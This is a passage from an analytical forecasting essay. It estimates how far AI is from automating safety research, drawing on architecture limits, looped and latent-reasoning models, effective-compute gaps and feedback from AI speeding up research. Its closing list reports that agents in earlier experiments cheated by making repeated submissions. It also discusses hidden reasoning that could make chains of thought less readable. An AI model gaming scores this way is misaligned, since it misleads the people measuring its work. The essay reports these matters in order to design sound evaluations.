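*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that these models can't solve problems outside TC⁰ either, even though they seem to have what the cup puzzle needs. In S4, the matrix A is the same for every token. In Mamba, it changes from token to token but only rescales each number in the state separately. In both cases the model can calculate all its states in parallel from sums and products. This makes training fast, but it also means a fixed-depth circuit can do the same calculation. A swap moves numbers from one place in the state to another, and the order of swaps matters, so neither kind of matrix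 can represent it.

In the paper's experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers all failed to learn a puzzle of this type for long sequences. A simple recurrent network learned it with one layer. So did a state-space model modified slightly so that the matrix that moves numbers around in its state depended on the current token.

Newer designs build on that modification and show that the 2022 conjecture was too strong. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrent networks whose state update is linear, meaning it uses only matrix multiplication and addition. Two of them, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, can solve problems beyond the transformer's limit (under the usual conjectures) and are nearly as easy to parallelise as a transformer. In theory, they need about three times as many sequential steps as a transformer for texts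 of 64,000 to a million tokens. Older recurrent networks with nonlinear updates can solve even harder problems, but they need about 16 to 20 times as many sequential steps as a transformer.

So the trade-off survives in a weaker form. Developers can buy some extra serial computation cheaply, but a large amount still slows training down.

### What the trade-off might preserve

Cirstea expected developers to keep preferring architectures that train in parallel, and he applied the same argument to Mamba. If he is right, the first systems to automate safety research will still do little serial reasoning in one forward pass, so they will have to spread long arguments over many passes. He thought a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher with a relatively weak forward pass was quite likely possible. When someone estimated a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while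 unable to do non-trivial goal-directed reasoning in a single pass, Cirstea replied that the probability should be much higher.

This would preserve the main features of today's systems through a series of component swaps. A developer could replace most of a transformer's attention layers with DeltaNet layers and still need a chain of thought for hard problems, though the chain might be shorter. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) presents a proof that models with both kinds of layer need fewer written steps for certain tasks, and its main example resembles Alibaba's published model Qwen3-Next.

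The argument has a weak point, because the theorems show that a model needs intermediate results it can feed back to itself, but not that those results must be words. A list of numbers would work as well or better, since it can carry more information than a token.

Text has a practical advantage over hidden states in training. When the steps are already written down, as in a textbook solution, the model can learn from all of them in parallel, whereas it has to compute each hidden state before it can start on the next. Reinforcement learning weakens this advantage, because a model that generates its own attempts already writes them one token at a time. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of compute, developers lose less by switching to hidden steps. Cirstea acknowledged that they might later replace written steps with less transparent recurrence.

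### Looped and latent-reasoning models

The looped transformer is the best-studied candidate for hidden recurrent reasoning. It passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. If the number of loops is fixed, the network still has fixed depth, so the 2022 theorem still applies. The theorem no longer applies only if the number of loops grows with the length of the problem.

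Loops cost as much compute as extra layers, and Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much they give in return. They trained 116 small models that all performed the same number of layer computations per token, with one, two, four or eight passes through a shared block. They then fitted a scaling law in which the size of the model is

effective parameters = parameters used once + r^φ × parameters in the loop

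where r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, looping a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks. If it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes are worth about 1.9 blocks but cost as much as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, at the training cost of an ordinary model with a billion.

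The looped model therefore needs about 1.7 times as much compute (0.24 OOM) to reach the same text error. At 1.2 OOMs a year, that is a delay of two or three months. A developer could easily accept this delay if looping had other benefits, and it may. Schwethelm and colleagues note that, in earlier comparisons at equal training compute, looped models did worse than non-looped ones on text prediction and factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. Text error may therefore understate looped models' value for research.

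In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) got a better result by adding loops partway through training, so that a model starts shallow and becomes deeper. At 10²⁰ operations, a model that grew this way matched an ordinary transformer with 1.36 times the compute. A model that grew by adding new layers instead matched one with 1.55 times the compute. Sharing weights between passes did not help by itself, which fits the findings of Schwethelm and colleagues.

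This result is important because the advantage grew with scale. Most researchers believe that changes of architecture improve the constant in a scaling law but not the exponent, so the benefit is the same at every scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues list two earlier exceptions, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs and of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers. For their own best design, they measured an advantage of 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10²¹ operations and project 2.7 times at 10²⁵.

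That is still a small change by historical standards. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.1, compared with 2.4 for transformers over LSTMs in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. A factor of 2.7 is 0.43 OOM, or a little over four months of progress at 1.2 OOMs a year. The projection also extends almost four OOMs beyond the largest model trained with the growing design. In the paper's headline comparison, that model matches the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 of 2020 with about a twentieth of the compute. The growing design accounts for a factor of only 1.8 of that saving, and other improvements since 2020 account for the remaining factor of about 11.

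An advantage that grows with scale also gives Cirstea's claim some support. The further away the target is, the more a developer gains from such a design, and the more likely developers are to adopt it. Suppose that switching would set a developer back six months, or 0.6 OOM. A design with an advantage of 0.43 OOM wouldn't make up for this within a short gap, but its advantage might grow enough to do so over a gap of ten OOMs, even at the modest rate just described.

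Nobody has published a looped model near the size of frontier systems. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, one group scaled a looped model to 3.5 billion parameters and found it competitive with ordinary models that have tens of billions. The largest looped model in the Ouro family has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 5 × 10²³ if four loops quadruple the compute. The higher estimate is nearly two OOMs below the illustrative figure for the best system of spring 2024.

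Running more loops at answering time, which should let a model think longer without writing anything, has also proved difficult. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the "unreliable scaling behavior" of existing looped models and proposes ways to correct it. Hidden reasoning is therefore a candidate for the next architecture, with modest measured gains so far. A forecaster with a two-year timeline can't dismiss it, because an architecture that arrived in that time would probably be a prototype of about this size today.

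### The record of architectural change

The estimates of past efficiency gains suggest that one change of architecture, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, mattered far more than the rest. In the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain comes from that switch and from a better balance between model size and training data, which isn't an architectural change.

Since the transformer was introduced, architecture has contributed much less. Patel and Han estimate that better recipes, which include training methods as well as architecture, account for about a third of the improvement from 2019 to 2025, measured in orders of magnitude. But they used small models, so they could have missed gains that appear only at scale.

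The gains from single changes are usually small. In the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants had at one point cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, an average gain of 14% each. Muon, a new rule for updating parameters during training, improves compute efficiency by about 40%, according to studies cited by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues.

Replacing layers can bring somewhat larger gains. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that keeps a summary of fixed size. They kept the training as similar as they could. The hybrid reached the same error on web text with 35% fewer tokens (0.19 OOM) and the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer (0.29 OOM). It also did much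 better on long documents. It was worse than Olmo 3 at programming after the first stage of training, but better after the second.

Forecasts of effective compute already include changes like these. Suppose that half of a 3-OOM gap has to come from better methods and that a typical improvement is worth 0.2 OOM. Closing the gap then takes seven or eight improvements, while closing a 1-OOM gap would take two or three. So a smaller gap means fewer swapped components and new training methods, but a forecaster who expects none should also expect slower progress.

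Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show which designs developers choose at larger scale. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which were among the strongest open models of 2025, are transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. For each token, the DeepSeek models use 8 of 256 specialised subnetworks plus one shared one, while Kimi K2 has 384 specialised subnetworks. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, also from 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, from 2026, are hybrids that combine attention with Gated DeltaNet or a close variant. Merrill, Li and colleagues write that developers haven't agreed whether the benefits of hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching. All these models produce text one token at a time, and the hybrids keep some attention layers.

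Outsiders don't know the designs of the leading closed models, because developers publish little about architecture and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal it. A system that writes a chain of thought could be an ordinary transformer, a hybrid or a looped model. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues mention another group's looped mixture-of-experts model, which used proprietary data and architecture and whose advantage grew with scale. A change in the flow of computation could already have happened without outsiders noticing, though this example doesn't show that any frontier system has loops.

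### Continuity or replacement

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes two main assumptions about continuity, which one of the company's research scientists discusses in AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). The first is "current paradigm continuation", the idea that developers will go on improving AI for the foreseeable future with more compute, more data and better algorithms for learning and search. The second is approximate continuity, which means that capabilities won't jump far ahead of these inputs. The first assumption is broad enough to include hybrids, new training methods and probably looped models, so it supports Cirstea's claim about a successor to language models. But it has little bearing on how computation flows or whether reasoning stays readable.

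Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, expects a different architecture to succeed language models. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system that picks one word after another does not really plan. He wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting abstract descriptions of what will happen next. Such a system would plan by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the ones that best meet its goals. His argument is about human-level intelligence in general. Safety research happens mostly in text and code, so the lack of physical understanding may matter less there, but the objection about planning applies directly to choosing experiments.

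Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, expects progress in language models to fall short of AGI until someone finds a missing idea, which might be a slight change to current architectures or something entirely new. Ruthenis compares technology to a search that moves in jumps, and gives the example that engineers did not arrive at the aeroplane by improving carriages. Ruthenis thinks major advances usually come from neglected lines of research and look continuous only in hindsight.

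Several commenters disputed the history. The transformer combined ideas that had appeared over several years, and a graph of text error over time shows no jump when it was introduced, only a possible change of slope of less than a factor of two. One commenter gave a 50% chance that another big architectural innovation would also at most change the slope, and expected little time for one before AGI.

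Ruthenis answered that smooth improvement in performance doesn't imply smooth change in design. A new approach often starts out worse than the old one, and people adopt it once it is slightly better, so performance follows a steady curve even as one technology replaces another. If that is right, a steady trend in effective compute or time horizons can continue through a change of architecture, so it would be weak evidence that today's designs will last.

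Another LessWrong commenter, who has longer timelines, suggested that recurrent architectures with hidden reasoning may not overtake transformers while transformers can still improve through scale, because the recurrent ones are hard to make work. The commenter expected growth in scale to slow to the pace of chip improvements by about 2030 or 2031. An AI that reaches a given target before then would probably be much like today's systems.

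LeCun and Ruthenis could accept this reasoning and most of Cirstea's, since they too connect a new architecture with a longer wait. Unlike him, they think current methods won't reach the target at all, so a reader they persuade has more reason to question his estimate of the gap than his inference that a small gap means fewer changes of architecture.

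## Combining the estimates and turning the gap into a date

Estimates of the gap between today's systems and AI that could do most safety research range from under 1 OOM to more than 8, depending on the method. Part of this spread is real disagreement, and the rest comes from the methods measuring different things. A forecaster therefore has to convert the estimates to the same quantity before averaging them.

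The first step is to choose a target, which in the example below is a thirtyfold speed-up in researchers' working time across all four kinds of safety research. The next is to express every requirement in terms of the same reference methods as the figure for today's systems. For example, after conversion from the methods of 2020, Tom Davidson's requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 4.9 OOMs above the illustrative figure for today's best system. Without the conversion, the gap would appear to be 6.8 OOMs.

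### A combined gap

Three groups of earlier results try to estimate the requirement itself and not a ceiling on it. All the figures that follow are illustrations.

| Method | Range of gaps | Centre used here |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safety research AI already does | 2.4 to 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Time horizons | 3.6 to 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Human ability scale | 2.5 to 3.3 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, the estimates average 3.5 OOMs. Suppose each method has a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs. If we treat the methods as rival answers, any of which could be right, we add the variance between them to the variance within them, which gives a combined standard deviation of 1.6 OOMs. This is safer than averaging them as if their errors were independent, which would give an overconfident 0.9.

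The three methods also share errors, which averaging doesn't remove. All three treat research ability as one quantity, so their estimates are too low if judgement improves more slowly than other skills. Allowing another 1 OOM for shared errors raises the standard deviation to √(1.6² + 1²) = 1.9 OOMs. The combined estimate is then a median of 3.5 OOMs with an 80% range of 1.1 to 5.9. The true gap is more likely to be above this range than below it, because correcting the error about judgement can only raise the estimate.

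Forecasters often leave out the disagreement between sources when they combine estimates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model of AI research, Karthik Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth that run from 1.1x to 3.2x a year. He calculates the spread of the pooled estimate by averaging the spreads of the four individual estimates, which ignores how far apart the estimates are.

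Epoch AI's direct approach gives an upper bound, so it shouldn't be averaged with the other three estimates. An upper bound rules out only the values above it, so it can only lower an estimate. For a text of 21,000 tokens the bound was 4.6 OOMs, and averaging it in would raise the centre to nearly 3.8. Cutting the distribution off at 4.6 OOMs would instead lower the median to 2.8. The example uses neither method, because the bound depends steeply on the length of the text and nobody knows which length is right.

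### From OOMs to years

Dividing the gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs) by the yearly growth in effective compute gives the number of years until the gap closes. Greenblatt's rule of thumb for that growth is 1.2 OOMs a year. The central estimate for 2024 to 2026 is about 1.5 OOMs a year, and half that rate would be roughly 0.7.

| Gap | 1.5 OOMs a year | 1.2 OOMs a year | 0.7 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
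| 1.1 OOMs | 0.7 years | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 3.5 OOMs | 2.3 years | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 5.9 OOMs | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 8.4 years |

Counting from autumn 2026, the middle row gives dates of early 2029, the second half of 2029, and late 2031. The size of the gap affects the wait most. Going from one end of the gap's 80% range to the other changes the wait more than fivefold, while lowering the rate from 1.5 to 0.7 only about doubles it. The gap accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance in the logarithm of the wait. Forecasters with limited time should therefore work on estimating what the target requires, especially for judgement, before refining the rate.

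At 1.2 OOMs per year, effective compute would grow by about 2.6 OOMs by the end of 2028, and the example gives roughly a one in three chance that this is enough. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by then at a bit below 30%. This agreement is weak evidence because the example borrows his rate and one of his rules. He had previously estimated around 15%, and he calls such guesses unstable. In this example, going from 15% to 30% is equivalent to cutting the median gap by about one OOM, from 4.6 to 3.6.

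### When the OOMs cancel

The gap and the rate are separate inputs in the table, but they are linked when an estimate extends a trend over time. The forecaster multiplied by a past rate to get the gap and now divides by a future rate to get the date. If the two rates are the same, they cancel, and the time remaining is the number of doublings times the doubling time.

Going from a 16-hour time horizon to a working year takes seven doublings, or 2.3 years at four months each. The efficiency rate affects the size of the gap in effective compute, but not the date when it closes. The forecast from MIRI for catch-up progress over the next year was about 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. If compute also grows fivefold a year, that interval implies effective compute growth of 1 to 3 OOMs a year. Over 2.3 years, this gives a gap of 2.3 to 7 OOMs.

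Someone who only wants to extend the trend can therefore leave effective compute out. Including it can even introduce an error, because calculating the gap with one published growth rate and dividing by another changes the date for no reason. Effective compute becomes useful when its future growth rate will differ from its past one. If it grew by 1.5 OOMs a year while the trend was forming and will grow by 0.7 OOMs a year from now on, the seven doublings will take 2.3 × 1.5 / 0.7 ≈ 5 years.

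The task-share and human-ability methods, by contrast, estimate the gap by comparing levels of ability, without using a doubling time, so an error in the rate directly changes the date. This is a good reason to keep each method's date separate as well as averaging the gaps.

### If growth in compute slows

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, lists power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. How much a slowdown in compute delays the date depends on whether efficiency slows too. Suppose compute growth halves from 0.7 to 0.35 OOM a year, and efficiency has been adding 0.5 OOM a year. If efficiency keeps that pace, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.85 OOMs a year, and a trend that would have taken 2.3 years takes 3.3. If efficiency had been adding 1.5 OOMs a year and kept doing so, the same 2.3-year trend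 would take only 2.8 years. If better methods depend on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed when they forecast delays of several years, both rates eventually halve and the wait approaches 4.6 years.

So once compute slows, the efficiency rate no longer cancels, and it matters how much of past progress came from each source.

The date also depends on when growth slows. If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year until the end of 2028 and by 0.6 after that, the median gap of 3.5 OOMs takes 3.6 years to close instead of 2.9. A gap of 5.9 OOMs takes 7.6 years instead of 4.9, while a gap of 1.1 is unaffected because it closes before the slowdown. A slowdown around 2029 would therefore mostly push back the late end of the range.

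Compute might also keep growing because better AI earns money that can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with feedback between areas of research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces runaway growth within six years. But chips take years to plan and make, so the economic feedback matters more for long gaps than for short ones.

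### If AI speeds up AI research

AI can also raise the rate before the target is reached by improving its own methods. If compute adds 0.7 OOM a year and efficiency adds 0.5, the total is 1.2 OOM a year and the median gap closes in 2.9 years. If AI doubles the pace of efficiency research, the total rises to 1.7 OOM a year and the gap closes in 2.1 years. Tripling the pace shortens this to 1.6 years.

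Whether such a speed-up would keep growing depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. Economists describe research with two constants. One, λ, measures how much faster progress gets with more research effort, and the other, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio is r:

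r = λ / β

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort, and each doubling of software takes

2^(β − λ)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and below 1 progress slows down.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have estimated r for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report the central values as 1.2 to 1.9, but only the 90% interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who published papers in each area, which misses company staff who publish nothing. Their data also come from years when compute grew very fast, so their estimates may attribute to better methods some gains that came from more compute. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after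 pre-training, and including these would raise r.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrive at a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They begin with 1.4, an estimate for image recognition, and adjust it five times:

- Better training also makes models more capable, which doubles r to 2.8.
- Improvements after pre-training raise it to about 4.
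- Compute for experiments would no longer grow, which lowers it to 3.
- Researchers would no longer get easy gains from ever larger hardware, which lowers it to 1.7.
- Ideas will have become harder to find by 2030, which lowers it to 1.2.

Each adjustment is partly guesswork, and the conclusion depends on these adjustments. Leaving out the one for improvements after pre-training alone gives about 0.8, which would imply a slowdown instead of acceleration.

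Estimates of r above 1 can also imply very different rates of acceleration. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden's medians imply a λ of only 0.3, after allowing for limited compute, and a β of 0.25. Each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last, so progress would be only about a third faster after nine doublings. Most of the gain in their median case comes from the initial jump at full automation, which they put at 8 times the recent pace of software progress, with a range of 2 to 32.

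The faster calculation also runs into practical limits. By its ninth doubling, software would be doubling every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that forecasters neglect the time each round of improvement takes, and that growth can't accelerate to infinity unless this time falls rapidly towards zero. Improving a finished model without retraining it would shorten each round, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

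### Feedback before and after full automation

In his Redwood Research essay on tenfold increases (OOMs) in effective compute, Greenblatt gives a median forecast that AI would gain about 6 OOMs in the first year after it fully automates AI R&D, or five years of progress at 1.2 OOMs a year. Davidson and Houlden's results are compatible with this. They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten. They count a year of recent progress as one OOM.

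A forecaster can't count those 6 OOMs toward reaching full automation, because they come after it. But they matter if AI automates capabilities research before safety research, as Jan Wehner expects. If safety research is still 2 OOMs short of automation at that point, closing the gap would take 20 months at 1.2 OOMs a year, but only four months at 6 OOMs a year.

Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether today's feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself before full automation. They define this as acceleration that continues without any growth in human labour or compute. They estimate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration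 "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. With feedback at 9% and the threshold at 15%, each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, which leads to another 0.6 times as large as that, and so on. Together these add up to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original improvement. If the figures stayed constant for long enough, growth in people and chips would produce efficiency gains 2.5 times as fast as without the loop. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast therefore doesn't show that the process sustains itself.

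Cunningham and his co-authors also describe a possible narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at tasks with clear scores, such as optimising code, while abilities that depend on slower feedback lag behind. Even the narrow gains can run out. For example, if training has two equally costly parts and AI makes one of them almost free, training becomes only about twice as efficient, a gain of 0.3 OOM.

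### Cheaper copies and a wider range of tasks

Most models of this feedback treat better AI as equivalent to more AI researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. He distinguishes efficiency gains, which make AI cheaper to run on tasks it can already do and so amount to having more copies, from capability gains, which let it do new tasks.

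In his model, the slower of capability and efficiency progress eventually determines the overall pace. More copies don't help once the remaining work needs people, and a wider range of tasks spreads the same copies more thinly. Acceleration lasts only if r is above 1 for both kinds of progress. He estimates an r of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

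Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on noisy historical data. The rate of efficiency progress is the most important input here, even though it cancels out of a simple trend forecast. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs exactly.

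The 1.07 is the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 in natural-logarithm units) divided by the growth of research staff (0.86). Small choices in the calculation can move it across the threshold. Leaving out the lowest of his four efficiency estimates raises it to 1.26. He acknowledges that his model omits compute for experiments, and counting that compute as a research input, an alternative he mentions, lowers the result to 0.80. He also acknowledges that the efficiency and staff figures cover different years.

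### Common errors

Most mistakes in combining these estimates leave a sign that a reader can check. The effects below use the worked figures above.

| Error | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Counting AI's acceleration twice | 1.5 years instead of 2.9 | With AI's help switched off, the model still matches last year's pace |
| Mixing base years | 6.8 OOMs instead of 4.9 | Converting both figures to a third year's methods changes the gap |
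| Changing the target midway | About 1.5 OOMs, or 15 months | The conclusion names an ability that the gap calculation never used |
| Averaging in a ceiling | 3.8 OOMs instead of 3.5 | A looser ceiling raises the central estimate |
| Using gains from after full automation to reach it | 7 months instead of 2.9 years | The assumed rate needs AI that doesn't exist yet |
| Confusing software progress with all progress | A factor of about two | The source holds compute constant, but the forecast doesn't |

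Counting acceleration twice is the easiest of these mistakes to make. The recent trend already includes whatever help AI gives its developers, so multiplying it by METR's factor of 1.9 adds the same help again. A forecast that models this help separately has to start from the slower pace people would have managed without it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, expect the move from human-driven to AI-driven progress to be gradual, so there is no clear date at which the extra speed-up starts. Davidson and Houlden add that weaker AI may already have found the easiest improvements before full automation, which would leave less for later systems to gain.

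Forecasters can also use the same term for different targets. "Full automation" could mean AI that replaces each researcher with one slightly better system, or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden use 30 copies per researcher, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast, and advise forecasters to pick one definition and keep it. A weaker definition gives an earlier date but a smaller jump in speed. If forecasters use a stronger one, much of the acceleration will have happened before the date they give for its start.

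## Observations that would test the estimate

Cirstea made his claim in 2024, so part of it can already be tested. Since then, effective compute has grown by roughly 3 to 6 OOMs, with a central estimate of 3.7, and nobody has reported a thirtyfold speed-up in safety research. How much this counts against the claim depends on how many OOMs he meant by "not many". The table below subtracts the growth since 2024 from three possible values of "not many".

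| Meaning of "not many" | Left if 3 OOMs gained | Left if 3.7 gained | Left if 6 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | −1.0 | −1.7 | −4.0 |
| 4 OOMs | 1.0 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| 6 OOMs | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0 |

A negative number means that AI should already have reached the target. If Cirstea meant two OOMs, his claim was wrong at face value, since even the lowest published rate of progress gives a gain of 2.2 OOMs. If he meant four, AI should be close to the target by now. If he meant six, the claim could still be true, though few people would describe six OOMs, a factor of a million, as "not many".

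Teams also need time to learn to use a new model. If this takes six months, as assumed in the target, only about 3 of the 3.7 OOMs arrived early enough to count, since effective compute grows by about 1.5 OOMs a year. That leaves 1 OOM to go in the four-OOM version.

Current speed-ups seem to be far below thirtyfold. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people reported tenfold gains or more on at least two of the three value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The respondents weren't a random sample, and most did not work on safety, but an unnoticed thirtyfold speed-up among safety researchers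 seems very unlikely.

### Whether anyone has really tried

The claim is untestable if Cirstea's proviso, "as long as we really try", can excuse any disappointing result. Defenders of the claim can reasonably cite the proviso, because the published experiments on safety problems were small. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on their agents, less than many companies pay one researcher in a month.

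Suppose someone in 2024 thought the three meanings equally likely to be the true requirement, and now estimates that effective compute has grown by 3.7 OOMs since then, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. Suppose also that a thirtyfold speed-up appears once effective compute is sufficient and somebody really tries. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how likely each requirement is now, given that no such speed-up has appeared. The figures are illustrative.

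| True requirement | Somebody certainly tried | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 3% | 22% | 32% |
| 4 OOMs | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| 6 OOMs | 60% | 43% | 35% |

Two and a half years without a thirtyfold speed-up nearly rule out the two-OOM requirement if it is certain that somebody tried to achieve one, but are hardly any evidence against it if almost nobody did.

Defenders of the low estimates should therefore say in advance what would count as trying. One possible standard is that a developer gives a safety team its best model for six months, spends as much on running it as on the team's salaries, and assigns engineers to build the software around it. If the team is still less than three times as fast after that, the result should count against the low estimates.

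The median respondent to METR's survey put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If the multiplier keeps growing at the past year's rate, it will be 3.1 in March 2027 and reach 30 in about mid-2032. If instead the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1 keeps growing at the past year's rate, which is how the AI Futures Project extrapolates coding uplift, the multiplier will be 4.3 in March 2027 and reach 30 in early 2029. Repeating the survey in March 2027 would test the respondents' forecast and help to choose between these two trends, although the 2025 figure relies on people's memory.

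### A scaling curve for safety research

The scaling curve that Cirstea asked for might use 200 tasks, 50 from each of the target's four kinds of work. Each task should start from a question and get the same blind review as in the target. People should do the tasks too, so that each task can be weighted by how long it takes them.

Most of these tasks don't exist yet. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write that current evaluations of AI research mostly cover software engineering, and they call for more evaluations of choosing ideas, interpretability and red teaming.

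The number of tasks matters because results on single tasks are erratic. In *EdgeBench* (2026), five frontier models worked on 134 agent tasks. Their progress over time on individual tasks included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and regressions, but the averages across tasks rose smoothly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) similarly cites an earlier finding that compute predicts a model's total score on a large set of tests, but not its score on any one of them.

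The models should come from one family, trained with one recipe at several sizes, so that only compute differs. Mixing families can hide the effect of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared frontier models from many developers and found no gain from extra compute on two mathematics benchmarks, but a clear gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each model also needs the same agent software, budget, time limit and number of attempts. Otherwise, better software for the newest model will look like a benefit of compute.

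Researchers can then fit a logistic curve like the one in the AI Futures Model, but with a ceiling:

score = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k × (log effective compute − midpoint)))

The ceiling is the highest score possible with any amount of compute, the midpoint is where the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar curve for pass rates, because a power law would eventually give pass rates above 100%.

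All the scores in this example are invented. Five models, each one OOM apart, score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, and the last is today's best. With a ceiling of 100%, the log odds of success, ln(score / (1 − score)), should rise in a straight line, and here they rise by 0.97 per OOM. The target scores of 68%, 91.8% and 98.6% are the shares of work given earlier for AI that is 50 times faster than people. The next table gives the fitted gaps, in OOMs, and how they shift when one thing changes.

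| Data | Threefold | Tenfold | Thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Best model scores 40%, not 50% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Best model scores 60%, not 50% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Smallest model scores 1%, not 2% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Original scores, ceiling of 80% | 1.3 | never | never |

Changing the smallest model's score by one percentage point changes the thirtyfold gap as much as changing the best model's score by ten. With 200 equally weighted tasks, one point is two tasks. A better fit would give less weight to very low scores, which are imprecise on this scale, but small models that fail nearly every task would still provide little information. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this problem by giving models hints at eleven levels, fitting one curve to all the results from the smallest models, and using it to predict how larger models do without hints.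 A hint for a research task could be the first few steps of a good experimental plan.

The ceiling is a worse problem because a curve that levels off at 80% passes within two points of all five original scores, but implies that current methods will never reach a tenfold speed-up. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same ambiguity in reinforcement learning, where a curve with a ceiling and a straight line against log compute both fitted the observed range. To test them, it fitted both to the results through training step 200 and compared their predictions with the results through step 350.

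For this reason, researchers should leave the largest models out of the fit and publish a forecast before testing them. This can work well on simpler tests. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues held back their largest model and predicted it would score 0.384 on a collection of language tests. It scored 0.387. In the invented example, a model one OOM beyond today's best should score 72% if the ceiling is 100% and 65% if it is 80%. With a standard error of about 3 points, that difference is barely detectable. At two OOMs, the predictions are 87% and 74%, which are easy to distinguish. If effective compute grows by 1.5 OOMs a year, models will reach that level in about 16 months.

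Several faults would spoil the curve:

- Leaked tasks. If solutions get into the training data, newer and larger models are likely to benefit most, so the curve becomes too steep and the gap looks too small. Writing new tasks for each round and comparing scores on old and new ones would expose this.
- Gamed scores. Agents in earlier experiments used repeated submissions to cheat, so each agent should get only one, on data it has never had a score for.
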